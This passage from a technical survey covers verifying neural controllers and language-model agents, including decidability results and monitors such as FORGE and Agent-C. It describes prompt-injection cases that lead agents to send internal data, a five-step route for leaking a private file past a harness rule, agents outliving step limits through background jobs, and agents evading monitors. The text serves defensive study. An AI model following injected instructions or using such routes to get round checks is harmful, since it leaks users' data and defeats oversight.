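A proof about a controller can sometimes be extended to a neural network that imitates it. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step, then applies the first action of the plan. With standard design choices and a linear plant, the cost of the best plan is a Lyapunov function on a certain invariant set. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) shows that a ReLU network can keep the loop inside this set if its actions differ from the predictive controller's by at most a small enough δ. The state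 then converges to a smaller set around 0 whose size is proportional to δ. The paper also calculates a width and depth at which such a network exists, but it does not guarantee that training will find one, so the error of a trained network still needs checking.

### Controllers with memory and questions about time

Linear temporal logic can express "always safe" and many other properties, such as that every run eventually reaches a goal, or that one condition holds until another becomes true. Hosseini and colleagues built a verifier for such properties that also handles controllers with memory. For these controllers, an invariant has to cover the memory as well as the plant's state.

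Their first unbounded experiment was a cart-pole, in which a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. They checked whether the cart always stays within 1 unit of the center and the pole's angle never exceeds a given limit. As printed, the formula limits the angle on one side only. They tested three trained controllers with four angle limits each, from π/40 to π/10, and allowed 10,000 seconds per check.

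| Recurrent neurons | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 | Violations of all four limits, each found in under 3 s |
| 32 | Proof for π/40 in 41 s, no proof for the other three limits |
| Two layers of 16 | Proofs for all four limits, each in under 12 s |

For the 32-neuron controller, two of the checks ran out of time and another ended after 7,571 seconds without finding an invariant. The paper does not explain these failures, which are puzzling because the 41-second proof that the pole never leans beyond π/40 also implies that it stays within the wider limits. All the results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart-pole's equations.

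The second experiment tested whether a pendulum eventually gets close to upright. If every run gets there within k steps, a bounded check proves it. To disprove it, the verifier searches for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state, including the same memory, without reaching the goal. The system can repeat this cycle forever. The sets in this search must be exact, because an over-approximation could contain a cycle that the system cannot follow. For a controller with two layers of ten neurons, three of the four checks ran out of time.

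In a deterministic system with one starting state, a lasso can also prove safety, as it does for the cycling machine. With several starting states or random outcomes, a lasso describes only one possible run, so proving safety requires an invariant.

### Safe systems without a usable invariant

For every safe system, the set of reachable states is an inductive invariant that avoids the unsafe set, but the reachable set may have no finite description that a verifier can check.

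Some safe piecewise-linear loops have no invariant that is a finite union of polyhedra with rational coefficients. If every safe loop had one, an algorithm could list all such unions and check each of them, and it would eventually prove any safe loop safe. The second section showed that no sound algorithm can prove every safe loop safe.

The argument applies to any family of certificates that an algorithm can list and check, including ReLU barrier certificates with rational weights. Larger networks or better training may allow more systems to be proved safe, but they cannot remove the limit.

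### Reading a failed proof

When a candidate fails, the verifier often returns a state inside the candidate whose successor lies outside. This alone does not make the system unsafe, since the loop may never reach that state from an initial state. The exact bounded search from the section on MILPs is one way to check. If a run from an initial state passes through that state and ends in the unsafe set, replaying the run confirms a real violation.

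If the loop cannot reach the state, the candidate is too large. In the growing machine, (1, 5, 3) was such a state, and adding the condition on counter 1 removed it. A candidate can also be too small. If the running example starts at 4, the candidate [3, 4] fails because the next state is 2.5. That state is safe if only values above 4 are unsafe, so the solution is to enlarge the candidate.

Sometimes no candidate of the chosen form can prove safety. For example, the run from 4 gets arbitrarily close to the unsafe set x ≤ 1 without reaching it. Any finite union of closed polyhedra that contains all the states of this run also contains 1. No continuous barrier certificate exists either, because B would have to be at most zero at all these states and therefore also at 1, which is unsafe. The half-open interval 1 < x ≤ 4 does prove safety, but only in exact arithmetic and without noise. For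 a physical system, it would therefore be better to redesign the controller than to look for a more refined invariant.

The tools' verdicts also differ in meaning. Bacci and colleagues' procedure returns "inconclusive" when a polyhedron touches the unsafe set. Hosseini and colleagues' tool reports a violation only if it computed the reachable states exactly, and otherwise returns "unknown". If Korda's search finds no Lyapunov function, the system may still be stable, and a polynomial of higher degree may prove it, although some stable continuous-time polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

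## Describing a language-model agent as a control loop

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions in its output, such as reading a file or running a command. The model's weights stay fixed, and the result of each action becomes part of the next input. This is the loop (P, N) that Schilling and Zimmermann define, except that most of the state is text.

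A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. A program picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The sequence the model receives is its context, and the context window is its maximum length. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers use attention to give each position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions.

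### Matching the parts

| Control loop | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Controller N | The model with its fixed weights, and the rule for picking tokens |
| State x | The context, files, databases, remote services and the harness's own variables |
| Action u | The model's output, for example a tool call |
| Plant P | The tools that carry out the call and change the state |

The harness is the ordinary program that joins these parts. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls and stops the loop. The model receives only the context, so the controller is N(x) = M(h(x)), where h is the part of the harness that selects the input and M is the model. N is still a function of the whole state x, so the definitions of reachability apply unchanged as long as the rule for picking tokens is deterministic.

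Suppose an agent has to repair a program that computes a sale price. The program's only line is "price + discount", but it should subtract the discount. The state is (c, f, d), where c is the context, f is the text of the file, and d is 0 while the agent runs and 1 once it has stopped. The first two steps are:

x₀ = (task, "price + discount", 0)

u₁ = N(x₀) = read the file

x₁ = P(x₀, u₁) = (task, u₁, "price + discount"; "price + discount"; 0)

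u₂ = N(x₁) = replace + with −

x₂ = P(x₁, u₂) = (task, u₁, "price + discount", u₂, "saved"; "price − discount"; 0)

In x₁ and x₂, semicolons separate the three parts of the state. The third action runs the tests and adds their result to the context, and the fourth sets d to 1. One possible target set contains every state where d is 1 and the file fails its tests. The agent would enter this set if it stopped right after reading the file.

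After the first step, the context contains a copy of the file. If a colleague changes the file before the second step, the copy is out of date, and the model's edit may be wrong. The plant must then either include a description of the colleague or allow several possible next states, as the plants with disturbances do.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, define agents in a similar way. Their state is a single string. A transformer reads it and chooses the next operation, a simple tool fetches the relevant part, a second transformer carries out the operation, and another tool writes the result back. On an arithmetic problem, the string changes like this:

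2 + 2 · 4 + 3

2 + 8 + 3

10 + 3

13

An experiment compared this loop with a single long response from the same model on 1,300 problems with up to 30 operators. At 30 operators, the loop was more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points for the three models tested. On short problems it was sometimes no better or even worse, because one error at any step makes the final answer wrong. With GLM4.5-air, the loop reduced mathematical errors from 341 to 126, but failures due to invalid or cut-off outputs rose from 11 to 90, probably because each extra call is another chance for such a failure.

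### Agents with unlimited storage

An agent with unlimited storage can carry out any computation, even if its model has a short context window. Schuurmans (2023) showed this for Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Without changing the model's weights, he connected it to an external memory that stores text under names, and used the two together to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 internal states and two tape symbols.

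The memory holds the tape, the position of the head and one prompt for each internal state. In state A, for example, the machine moves right and goes to state B if it reads a 0, and moves right and stays in A if it reads a 1. One step works as follows:

1. The harness fetches the prompt for state A and inserts the symbol under the head.
2. The model works out which of the two cases applies and outputs a short line with the symbol to write, the direction of the move and the name of the next prompt.
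3. The harness finds these assignments by matching text patterns and updates the memory.

The model only has to handle 29 prompts, one for each combination of state and symbol, except that a state that ignores the symbol has a single prompt. Schuurmans ran all 29 and checked the outputs. The harness thus reduces a huge input space to one that a person can check completely.

The simulation did not work with every model he tried, and prompts of the form "if, then, else" did not give reliable results. It also requires the model to always pick the highest-scoring token. He limited the harness to simple pattern matching and counting so that it could not do the computing by itself. Even so, a table with 29 entries could replace the model, so the result depends more on the loop and its memory than on the model's abilities.

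No algorithm can decide, for every initial memory content, whether this fixed agent ever halts. The same is true of the universal recurrent network that Siegelmann and Sontag built in 1992.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the external memory and stored everything in the text. The model reads a few symbols at the front of a long text and appends its output to the end, and then the window moves forward by one symbol, so the text works as a queue. If the model always copies the symbol it reads, the text abc becomes bca and then cab.

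The model must sometimes output two symbols instead of one, because otherwise the text could never grow and the system could use only as much memory as its input occupies. Schuurmans and colleagues translated the same universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules for such a queue. They found a single system prompt with which gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly, again always taking the highest-scoring token.

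The model is described as unaided, but a program still has to store the growing text and move the window. In ordinary use, the model's next token goes directly after the text it has just read, not at the end of a much longer text, so a chat session does not have this power.

### Transformers built for the purpose

Other proofs choose a transformer's weights by hand instead of prompting an existing model. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, also treat the text as a queue but generate it in the ordinary way. The oldest token drops out of the window when a new one enters, so the window must be as long as the queue. They prove that windows of length s give a transformer of fixed size exactly the power of a Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to s. Simulating t steps of a machine with s tape cells takes a number of tokens proportional to t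 · s.

Qiao and colleagues seem to contradict this by proving that a single transformer with finite precision cannot carry out every computation, however much text it generates before answering. For example, it cannot add up 1 + 1 + … + 1 correctly for every number of ones. The results differ because Li and Wang adjust the encoding of token positions to the length of the window, while leaving the other parameters alone. Qiao and colleagues keep everything fixed, so with finite precision the position codes eventually repeat.

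Qiao and colleagues' transformers can simulate any Turing machine when given an external memory and simple tools. The precision they need depends on the machine's number of internal states, not on the length of the input.

Precision also matters for the attention weights. Transformers usually compute these weights with softmax, which makes each one proportional to e raised to the position's score. If one position's score is 5 higher than all the others, it gets 60% of the attention in a text of 100 tokens but only about 0.015% in a text of a million. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) avoids this dilution by multiplying the scores by log n, where n is the length of the text, and does not round the scores to a fixed precision. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the number of bits for the attention weights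 grows with log log t, where t bounds the length of the computation. For 2⁶⁴ steps, log₂ log₂ t is only 6.

| Construction | Model | Unlimited part | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans | Flan-U-PaLM 540B | External memory | Highest-scoring token, harness that matches text patterns |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | gemini-1.5-pro-001 | Text outside the window | Highest-scoring token, output added at the far end |
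| Li and Wang | Built by hand, fixed number of bits | Context window | Position codes adjusted to the window, attention only to the highest scores |
| *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* | Built by hand | Context | Scores scaled by log n, no fixed precision |
| Qiao and colleagues | Built by hand, finite precision | External memory | Tools that run in linear time |

The hand-built transformers show what a transformer can do with some choice of weights, but training may produce something very different. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this field, describes connecting such results to trained models as a central open challenge.

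Reachability can be undecidable for an agent that runs code, even without these constructions. Suppose the model always outputs the same command, which runs a script for ten more seconds, and the script saves its progress to a disk of unlimited size. The script can be any program, so deciding whether it ever writes a certain file is the halting problem. Being able to predict every output of the model would not provide a general way to answer the question. Akintunde and colleagues used the same idea in their proof, where the network always outputs the same action.

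### Finite storage

Real agents have finite storage. Without external storage, an agent's state is its context. As Schuurmans notes, a deterministic model that reads texts of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton. Reachability is then decidable, as it is for control loops with finite precision.

This is of no practical use for a typical model. One with 10⁵ possible tokens and a window of 10⁶ tokens has 10 to the power 5,000,000 different full contexts. An algorithm that follows one run and counts its steps could take that many steps to finish, although its counter would need only about two megabytes. Li and Wang's result suggests there is no general shortcut, because a transformer can use its window as the tape of a Turing machine, just as a finite-precision loop can use its state variables.

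Individual runs can still be easy to settle, for example if the model starts repeating a sentence and the whole context window returns to an earlier state. A run also ends quickly if the harness stops the agent when the context is full. However, each case covers only one starting prompt.

Files add far more states. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 × 10¹² bits, so it can have about 10 to the power 2.4 × 10¹² possible contents. An agent with internet access can also store data on other people's computers, and then nobody can say exactly how much storage it has.

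### A limit on the number of steps

Most harnesses limit how many times an agent may call its model. Reachability is decidable under such a limit if three other conditions hold:

- Each output has a maximum length.
- Every tool call ends.
- The tools' code and all the data they use are known.

If the starting state is also known and the model always takes the highest-scoring token, checking the agent only requires running it once in a copy of its environment. Checking is harder when some inputs are unknown. For example, someone may want to know whether any web page could cause the agent to delete a certain file. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible pages of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try.

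For a single pass through the model, the reachability question is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a given transformer accepts any input text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study this problem for encoders, which read a text and output a number. They prove that it is undecidable if the text can have any length, even when the precision grows only with the logarithm of that length. Checking a single pass through a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs is NP-complete and therefore decidable. A transformer applies the same weights to a text of any length, so one pass can check a record of an arbitrarily long computation.

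The problem is decidable if the length has an upper limit n. Its complexity depends on how the input encodes n, just as it depended on the encoding of k for control loops. It is NP-complete if n is in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if n is in binary.

Fixed-width arithmetic also makes the problem decidable for texts of any length, but it remains hard. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers in which every attention head picks out exactly one position. This places it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs at least double exponential time in the worst case.

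The proof relies on small transformers that accept only very long texts. One of their examples accepts lists of all four-digit binary numbers in order, where each number is followed by a letter and a separator:

0000a#0001b#0010c# … 1111b#

The transformer checks that each number is one more than the number before it and that neighboring letters form a permitted pair. The shortest text it accepts has 16 · 6 = 96 symbols. With 20 digits instead of four, the transformer is only moderately larger, but the shortest accepted text has about 23 million symbols. Bergsträßer and colleagues use such numbers as addresses on the tape of a Turing machine to obtain shortest accepted texts of doubly exponential length.

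| Transformer | Length of the text | Complexity of satisfiability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with exact arithmetic | Any | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder with precision logarithmic in the length | Any | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder with exact arithmetic | At most n, in unary | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder with exact arithmetic | At most n, in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
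| Encoder with fixed-width arithmetic and periodic position codes | Any | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder with fixed-width arithmetic and any position codes | Any | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Each attention head picks one position | Any | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

The last row does not contradict the NEXPTIME bound, because the two papers define attention differently. In Sälzer and colleagues' definition, attention averages over positions, whereas Bergsträßer and colleagues' definition can restrict each head to earlier or later positions and make it select the nearest or farthest match.

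Replacing the transformer with another architecture may not help. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) shows that satisfiability is also undecidable for networks that read a text one token at a time and update an internal state. The proof is a reduction from counter machines like those Schilling and Zimmermann use in theirs.

These are worst-case results, so a particular model may be easier to check, but size is still an obstacle. The controllers in the 2026 verification competition had at most a thousand neurons, whereas large language models have billions of parameters. Attention also multiplies computed values together, so a transformer is not piecewise linear and has no exact translation into a MILP. Sälzer and colleagues describe the existing methods for verifying transformers as incomplete.

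### An environment without equations

The pendulum's plant consists of two equations, but no equations describe what a web page will contain tomorrow or how a person will reply to an email. A proof can cover this uncertainty by allowing every possible text as a reply, just as a plant with a disturbance allows a range of next states. This is sound but usually too cautious to be useful, because the model would have to avoid the harmful action for every text that anyone could write, and most models probably would not.

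Measurements and physics can justify the limits on a drone's wind disturbance. A tighter description of a language-model agent's environment is harder to justify, because the agent often deals with people who can adapt to it, and an attacker will look for texts that the description leaves out.

Unsafe states are also harder to define. "Position at least 9" is a linear inequality, and "the file customers.db no longer exists" is just as precise. But "the agent has sent private information to someone who should not have it" depends on what the information means, who the recipient is and what the owner agreed to, and the recorded state may include none of these. A proof about a simpler target set, such as "the agent has sent an email outside the company", covers only that set.

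Text also lacks the geometry that set propagation relies on. A small box around a drone's position contains states that call for similar actions, so one linear bound can cover the whole box. But two instructions that differ only in the word "not" are one token apart and call for opposite actions, while two texts with the same meaning may have no words in common.

### Sampling

Agents often pick tokens at random according to the model's scores. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, softmax gives token i the probability

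exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

where T is a setting called the temperature. The exponential function is always positive, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite sequence of tokens. If any sequence of outputs would lead to an unsafe state, then that state is reachable. For an agent with a tool that can delete files, the answer to "can it delete this file?" is therefore always yes, no matter how well its developers trained it.

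Many harnesses cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the first two, and their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. This makes some sequences impossible, so the yes-or-no question of reachability is meaningful again. Rounding has a similar but much weaker effect. In 32-bit arithmetic at T = 1, a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets probability exactly zero.

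Without such a cut-off, the useful quantity is the probability of reaching an unsafe state, which also depends on the horizon. Suppose each step has a probability p > 0 of leading to an unsafe state, whatever happened before. The probability of staying safe for k steps is then (1 − p)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows, so an agent that never stops reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. With p = 10⁻⁶, the probability of reaching one within a million steps is about 63%.

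An agent that can finish its task has a better chance. If it stops with probability s at each step, the probability that it reaches the unsafe state before stopping is

p / (p + s)

For p = 10⁻⁶ and s = 0.05, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The probabilistic barrier certificates in the previous section bound the same kind of quantity for controllers with noisy sensors, but they need a model of the plant.

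In a real agent, p varies with what the agent reads. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains instructions from an attacker and the model follows them half the time. The risk per page is then 5 × 10⁻⁵, even if the model almost never does harm on any other page. An average over ordinary tasks can miss this risk.

Qiao and colleagues suggest that long contexts make sampling less reliable. They prove that changing one token of a text other than the last changes the scores for the next token by at most

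C · (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where n is the length of the text, L is the number of layers and C depends on the model. In a long calculation, changing one digit can change the correct answer, but the scores hardly change. The right and wrong tokens must therefore get closer and closer scores as n grows, which makes a wrong choice more likely. The bound says little about current models, though. With 50 layers, it grows with n until the text has about 2 × 10²¹ tokens and only then starts to fall.

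Random choices also cause errors when a language model simulates a Turing machine. If each step has a 10⁻⁶ chance of being wrong, a run of a million steps has only a 37% chance of finishing without an error. A code-running tool avoids this problem because the model only has to start the program.

### Whether containment is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. Suppose a procedure could decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Take any program T with an input I and build a new program:

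1. Run T on I.
2. When T has finished, do something harmful.

If running T is itself harmless, the new program does harm exactly when T halts. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a universal Turing machine can run, and conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

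The proof is correct, but like the other undecidability proofs, it concerns a procedure for all programs and assumes unlimited memory. A sound checker that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless is still possible, and whether it is useful depends on how many harmless programs it blocks.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard. They argue that developers can instead build a system from operations already proved to be aligned, and require it to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

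This is a good reply to the claim that undecidability makes guarantees impossible. A developer needs a proof for only one system, and can choose a system for which a proof exists. But halting alone does not make a system safe, since an agent can delete a database in its first step and then stop. A system that always halts can also take too much computation to check, as the results on transformers with texts of limited length show. Nobody has built a capable language model from operations with proofs of alignment, so the proposal does not apply to the models that agents use today.

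A step limit in the harness does not guarantee halting either. An agent that may call its model 50 times can use one of those calls to start a background process or schedule a job on another computer, and these continue after the agent stops. To guarantee that the whole closed loop halts, the limit has to cover every program the agent can start.

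## Getting guarantees for a language-model agent that uses tools

Current verifiers cannot analyze the weights of a large language model, but the harness and many of the tools are ordinary programs. A developer can prove that these programs prevent a harmful action whatever the model outputs. Run-time checks, statistical models of past runs, and tests give progressively weaker guarantees, because each relies on more assumptions about the agent and its surroundings than the one before.

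### Allowing the model to output anything

The strongest method assumes nothing about the model. A verifier treats each model output as an arbitrary input to the harness and checks that no sequence of outputs leads to an unsafe state. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) formalizes this by treating everything the program does not determine, including model outputs, clock times and human decisions, as one arbitrary sequence of responses.

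For an agent that samples tokens without a cut-off, this assumption is exact, since every output has a positive probability.

Take the rule that the agent must not send a message after reading a private file. The harness stores a bit p, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the agent opens a private file. While p is 1, the harness refuses to send messages. A second bit v would become 1 if a message went out while p was 1, so the unsafe states are those with v = 1. The table shows what each action does to (p, v):

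| Action | From (0, 0) | From (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public file | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Read a private file | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Send a message | (0, 0) | Refused, stays (1, 0) |
| Stop | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

No action leads out of the set {(0, 0), (1, 0)}, so this set is an inductive invariant. The rule therefore holds for runs of any length, with any model and any prompt. Without the refusal, sending a message from (1, 0) would lead to (1, 1).

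The proof covers only the actions in the table. Suppose the agent can also write notes and start a new session, which empties its context and sets p back to 0. It can then leak a private file in five actions:

1. Read the private file.
2. Copy it into the notes.
3. Start a new session.
4. Read the notes.
5. Send a message.

A verifier finds this sequence if its model of the system tracks whether the notes contain private text. The developer can then fix the harness so that it treats notes as private if the agent wrote them while p was 1. A tool that runs arbitrary scripts is more dangerous, because a single script can read a file and send it. The harness has to run such scripts without network access or refuse to run them.

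Larger harnesses need an automatic check. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that extracts the graph of possible steps from programs written in four common agent frameworks and checks it before deployment. Of 18 workflows, five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten lacked a human approval step that the policy required. Checking a graph of 5,000 nodes took less than a second.

### What a strict rule costs

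The rule about private files also blocks harmless tasks. For example, the agent can't look up a free hour in its user's private calendar and email it to a colleague.

Information-flow control attaches labels such as "private" or "untrusted" to each piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system in which a model's output takes on the labels of the messages the model has read, because nobody can tell exactly which of them influenced it. Labels can therefore spread to almost everything the agent does. The harness checks the labels before each tool call.

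Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much an information-flow policy reduces task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, email and workplace chat. In some runs, the text the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. In runs without attacks, agents completed 83.7% of tasks when their only protection was a prompt that repeated the user's request, and 33.2% when the policy was added.

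Some systems limit the spread of labels by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), systems based on information-flow control generally trust the planning model, the user and the tools. Their guarantees therefore depend on more assumptions than a proof that holds for any model output.

### Checking each action before it runs

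A harness can allow more tasks if it takes into account the details of each action and what happened earlier in the run. A run-time monitor checks every proposed action against a formal policy and blocks any action that breaks a rule. The resulting guarantee also covers every possible model output, but it depends on the facts the monitor collects during the run.

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE. Its users write policies in Datalog, a language of if-then rules over a finite list of facts, so every check ends with a definite answer. One rule blocks a message to an outside recipient if the message depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data.

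Suppose an agent has to summarize a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent reads the document, opens a sensitive file and proposes an email to the attacker. FORGE records which earlier events each event may depend on and assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its context. The email therefore depends on both the document and the file, so FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only one of them, this rule would allow the email.

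FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, as long as FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts FORGE records are correct.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, focus on the order of actions. One of their rules for an online shop allows the agent to look up an order only if it has already identified a customer by email address and that customer owns the order. Their system, Agent-C, works as follows:

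1. The model proposes a tool call or part of one.
2. Agent-C translates the rules and the record of the run into a logical formula.
3. An SMT solver checks whether the call would break a rule.
4. If it would, the model has to generate a different call. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C inserts an error message that has no other effect.

They prove that every call that passes this check keeps the run within the rules.

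The next table shows results for both systems. τ-bench and its later version τ²-Bench simulate customer service for a shop and an airline. The FORGE results for τ²-Bench are averages over three models. The AgentDojo agents had the repeated-request prompt both with and without FORGE.

| Test | Measure | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
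| FORGE, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | Tasks completed under attack | 72.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, τ²-Bench airline | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE, τ²-Bench shop | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs within the policy | 93.0% | 100% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks completed within the policy | 76.5% | 80.5% |
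| Agent-C, τ-bench airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs within the policy | 70.0% | 100% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks completed within the policy | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench shop, Qwen3-32B | Tasks completed within the policy | 25.5% | 53.3% |

Agent-C's 100% follows from the theorem, since the system blocks any call that would break the rules. A more independent test used 17 tasks in which a simulated customer tried to make the shop's agent do something forbidden. Each task had a hand-written list of harmful actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took harmful actions in 29% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

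Monitors can increase the number of completed tasks because a blocked agent can try again. A customer-service task counts as completed only if the agent follows the policy, so preventing a violation can turn a failure into a success. On AgentDojo, however, FORGE also blocked actions that harmless tasks needed, and fewer tasks succeeded.

The check itself takes little time. FORGE's median decision on τ²-Bench took less than a millisecond, and tasks took at most 7% longer. In a small experiment with files and email, runs took 35% to 104% longer, partly because agents called the model again after a blocked action. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

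Other evidence on completed tasks is less favorable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior. One of these, *The Verifier Tax* (2026), also used τ-bench. Its monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation, because they switched to unsafe actions that the monitor missed. The studies used different models and monitors, so they do not show why the results differ so much. The review gave the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest certainty rating, and each of those claims rests on only one or two studies.

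### Estimating risk from logged runs

A rule that blocks single actions may act too late if a series of harmless steps has already made an accident likely. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the probability that an agent will break a rule later in its run. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their method has four steps:

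1. Describe each state by a few yes-or-no facts, here whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether ten minutes have passed.
2. Count how often each combination of facts follows each other combination in logged runs, and turn the counts into probabilities. In one log, the stove came on in 31 of 184 steps that started with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, or 17%.
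3. Use a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes probabilities in such models, to find the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from each combination.
4. During a run, look up the current combination and intervene if the probability of staying safe is below a chosen threshold.

The result is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The chain has finitely many states, so the model checker can handle an unbounded horizon.

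Wang and colleagues tested two interventions on simulated household tasks. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
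| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The computed probabilities are correct for the Markov chain but may be wrong for the agent. Suppose the log contains ten trips out of the kitchen with the stove on. On nine trips the robot returns after one minute, and on the tenth it stays away for ten minutes. From the state "stove on, robot away, ten minutes not yet passed", the log contains nine returns, nine minutes in which the robot stayed away and one step into the unsafe state. The chain gives a 10% probability of a violation, which is correct only at the start of a trip.

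After five minutes, only the long trip can still be under way, so a violation is certain if the robot behaves as it did in the log. But the three facts are the same as at the start, so the chain still gives 10%. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would not intervene. (ProbGuard adds one to each count so that a possible step missing from the log does not get probability zero. This raises the estimate to about 17%, which is still too low to trigger the monitor.)

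Adding facts about the time away would correct this error, but logging more trips of the same kind would not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantees do not cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts.

The guarantees also need more data than the experiments had. To estimate the risk in the household tasks to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs, but they used 30 per task. Even with enough runs, the true risk could be as high as 11% when the estimate is 1%. Warnings change the agent's behavior, so a log of runs without a monitor may not predict what happens after a warning.

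### What a test without failures shows

Testing requires no model of the agent. If an agent fails in a proportion p of runs, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1% per run. After five such runs, it is 45%. In one experiment, Palumbo and colleagues tried five attacks against FORGE, and none succeeded. This would be very weak statistical evidence, so the guarantee has to come from the design of the monitor.

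A small failure rate per run adds up the same way a small risk per step does. At 0.1% per run, the probability of at least one failure is 9.5% in 100 runs and more than 99.99% in 10,000. To support the claim that the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs is at most 1%, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure.

The runs must also be independent samples of the situations that matter. Running each of 100 tasks 30 times gives 3,000 runs but only 100 different tasks. If the agent does the same thing every time, the repetitions add no information, and the bound for new tasks of the same kind is about 3%.

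The result is weaker still if the inputs in use differ from those in the test. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test runs included an attacker's instructions. Thirty runs without a failure support a bound of only about 10% for such inputs. If the share of such inputs rises from 1% in the test to 20% in use, the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 2%. If the test included no attacks, it gives no bound for them. Attackers can also search for texts that make the agent fail.

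A test result applies to the model and harness together. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which checks whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act, the same Claude model succeeded in 67.2% of cases in one harness and 63.4% in another. If the harness changes, earlier runs do not count towards the bound unless the tester can show that the change makes no difference.

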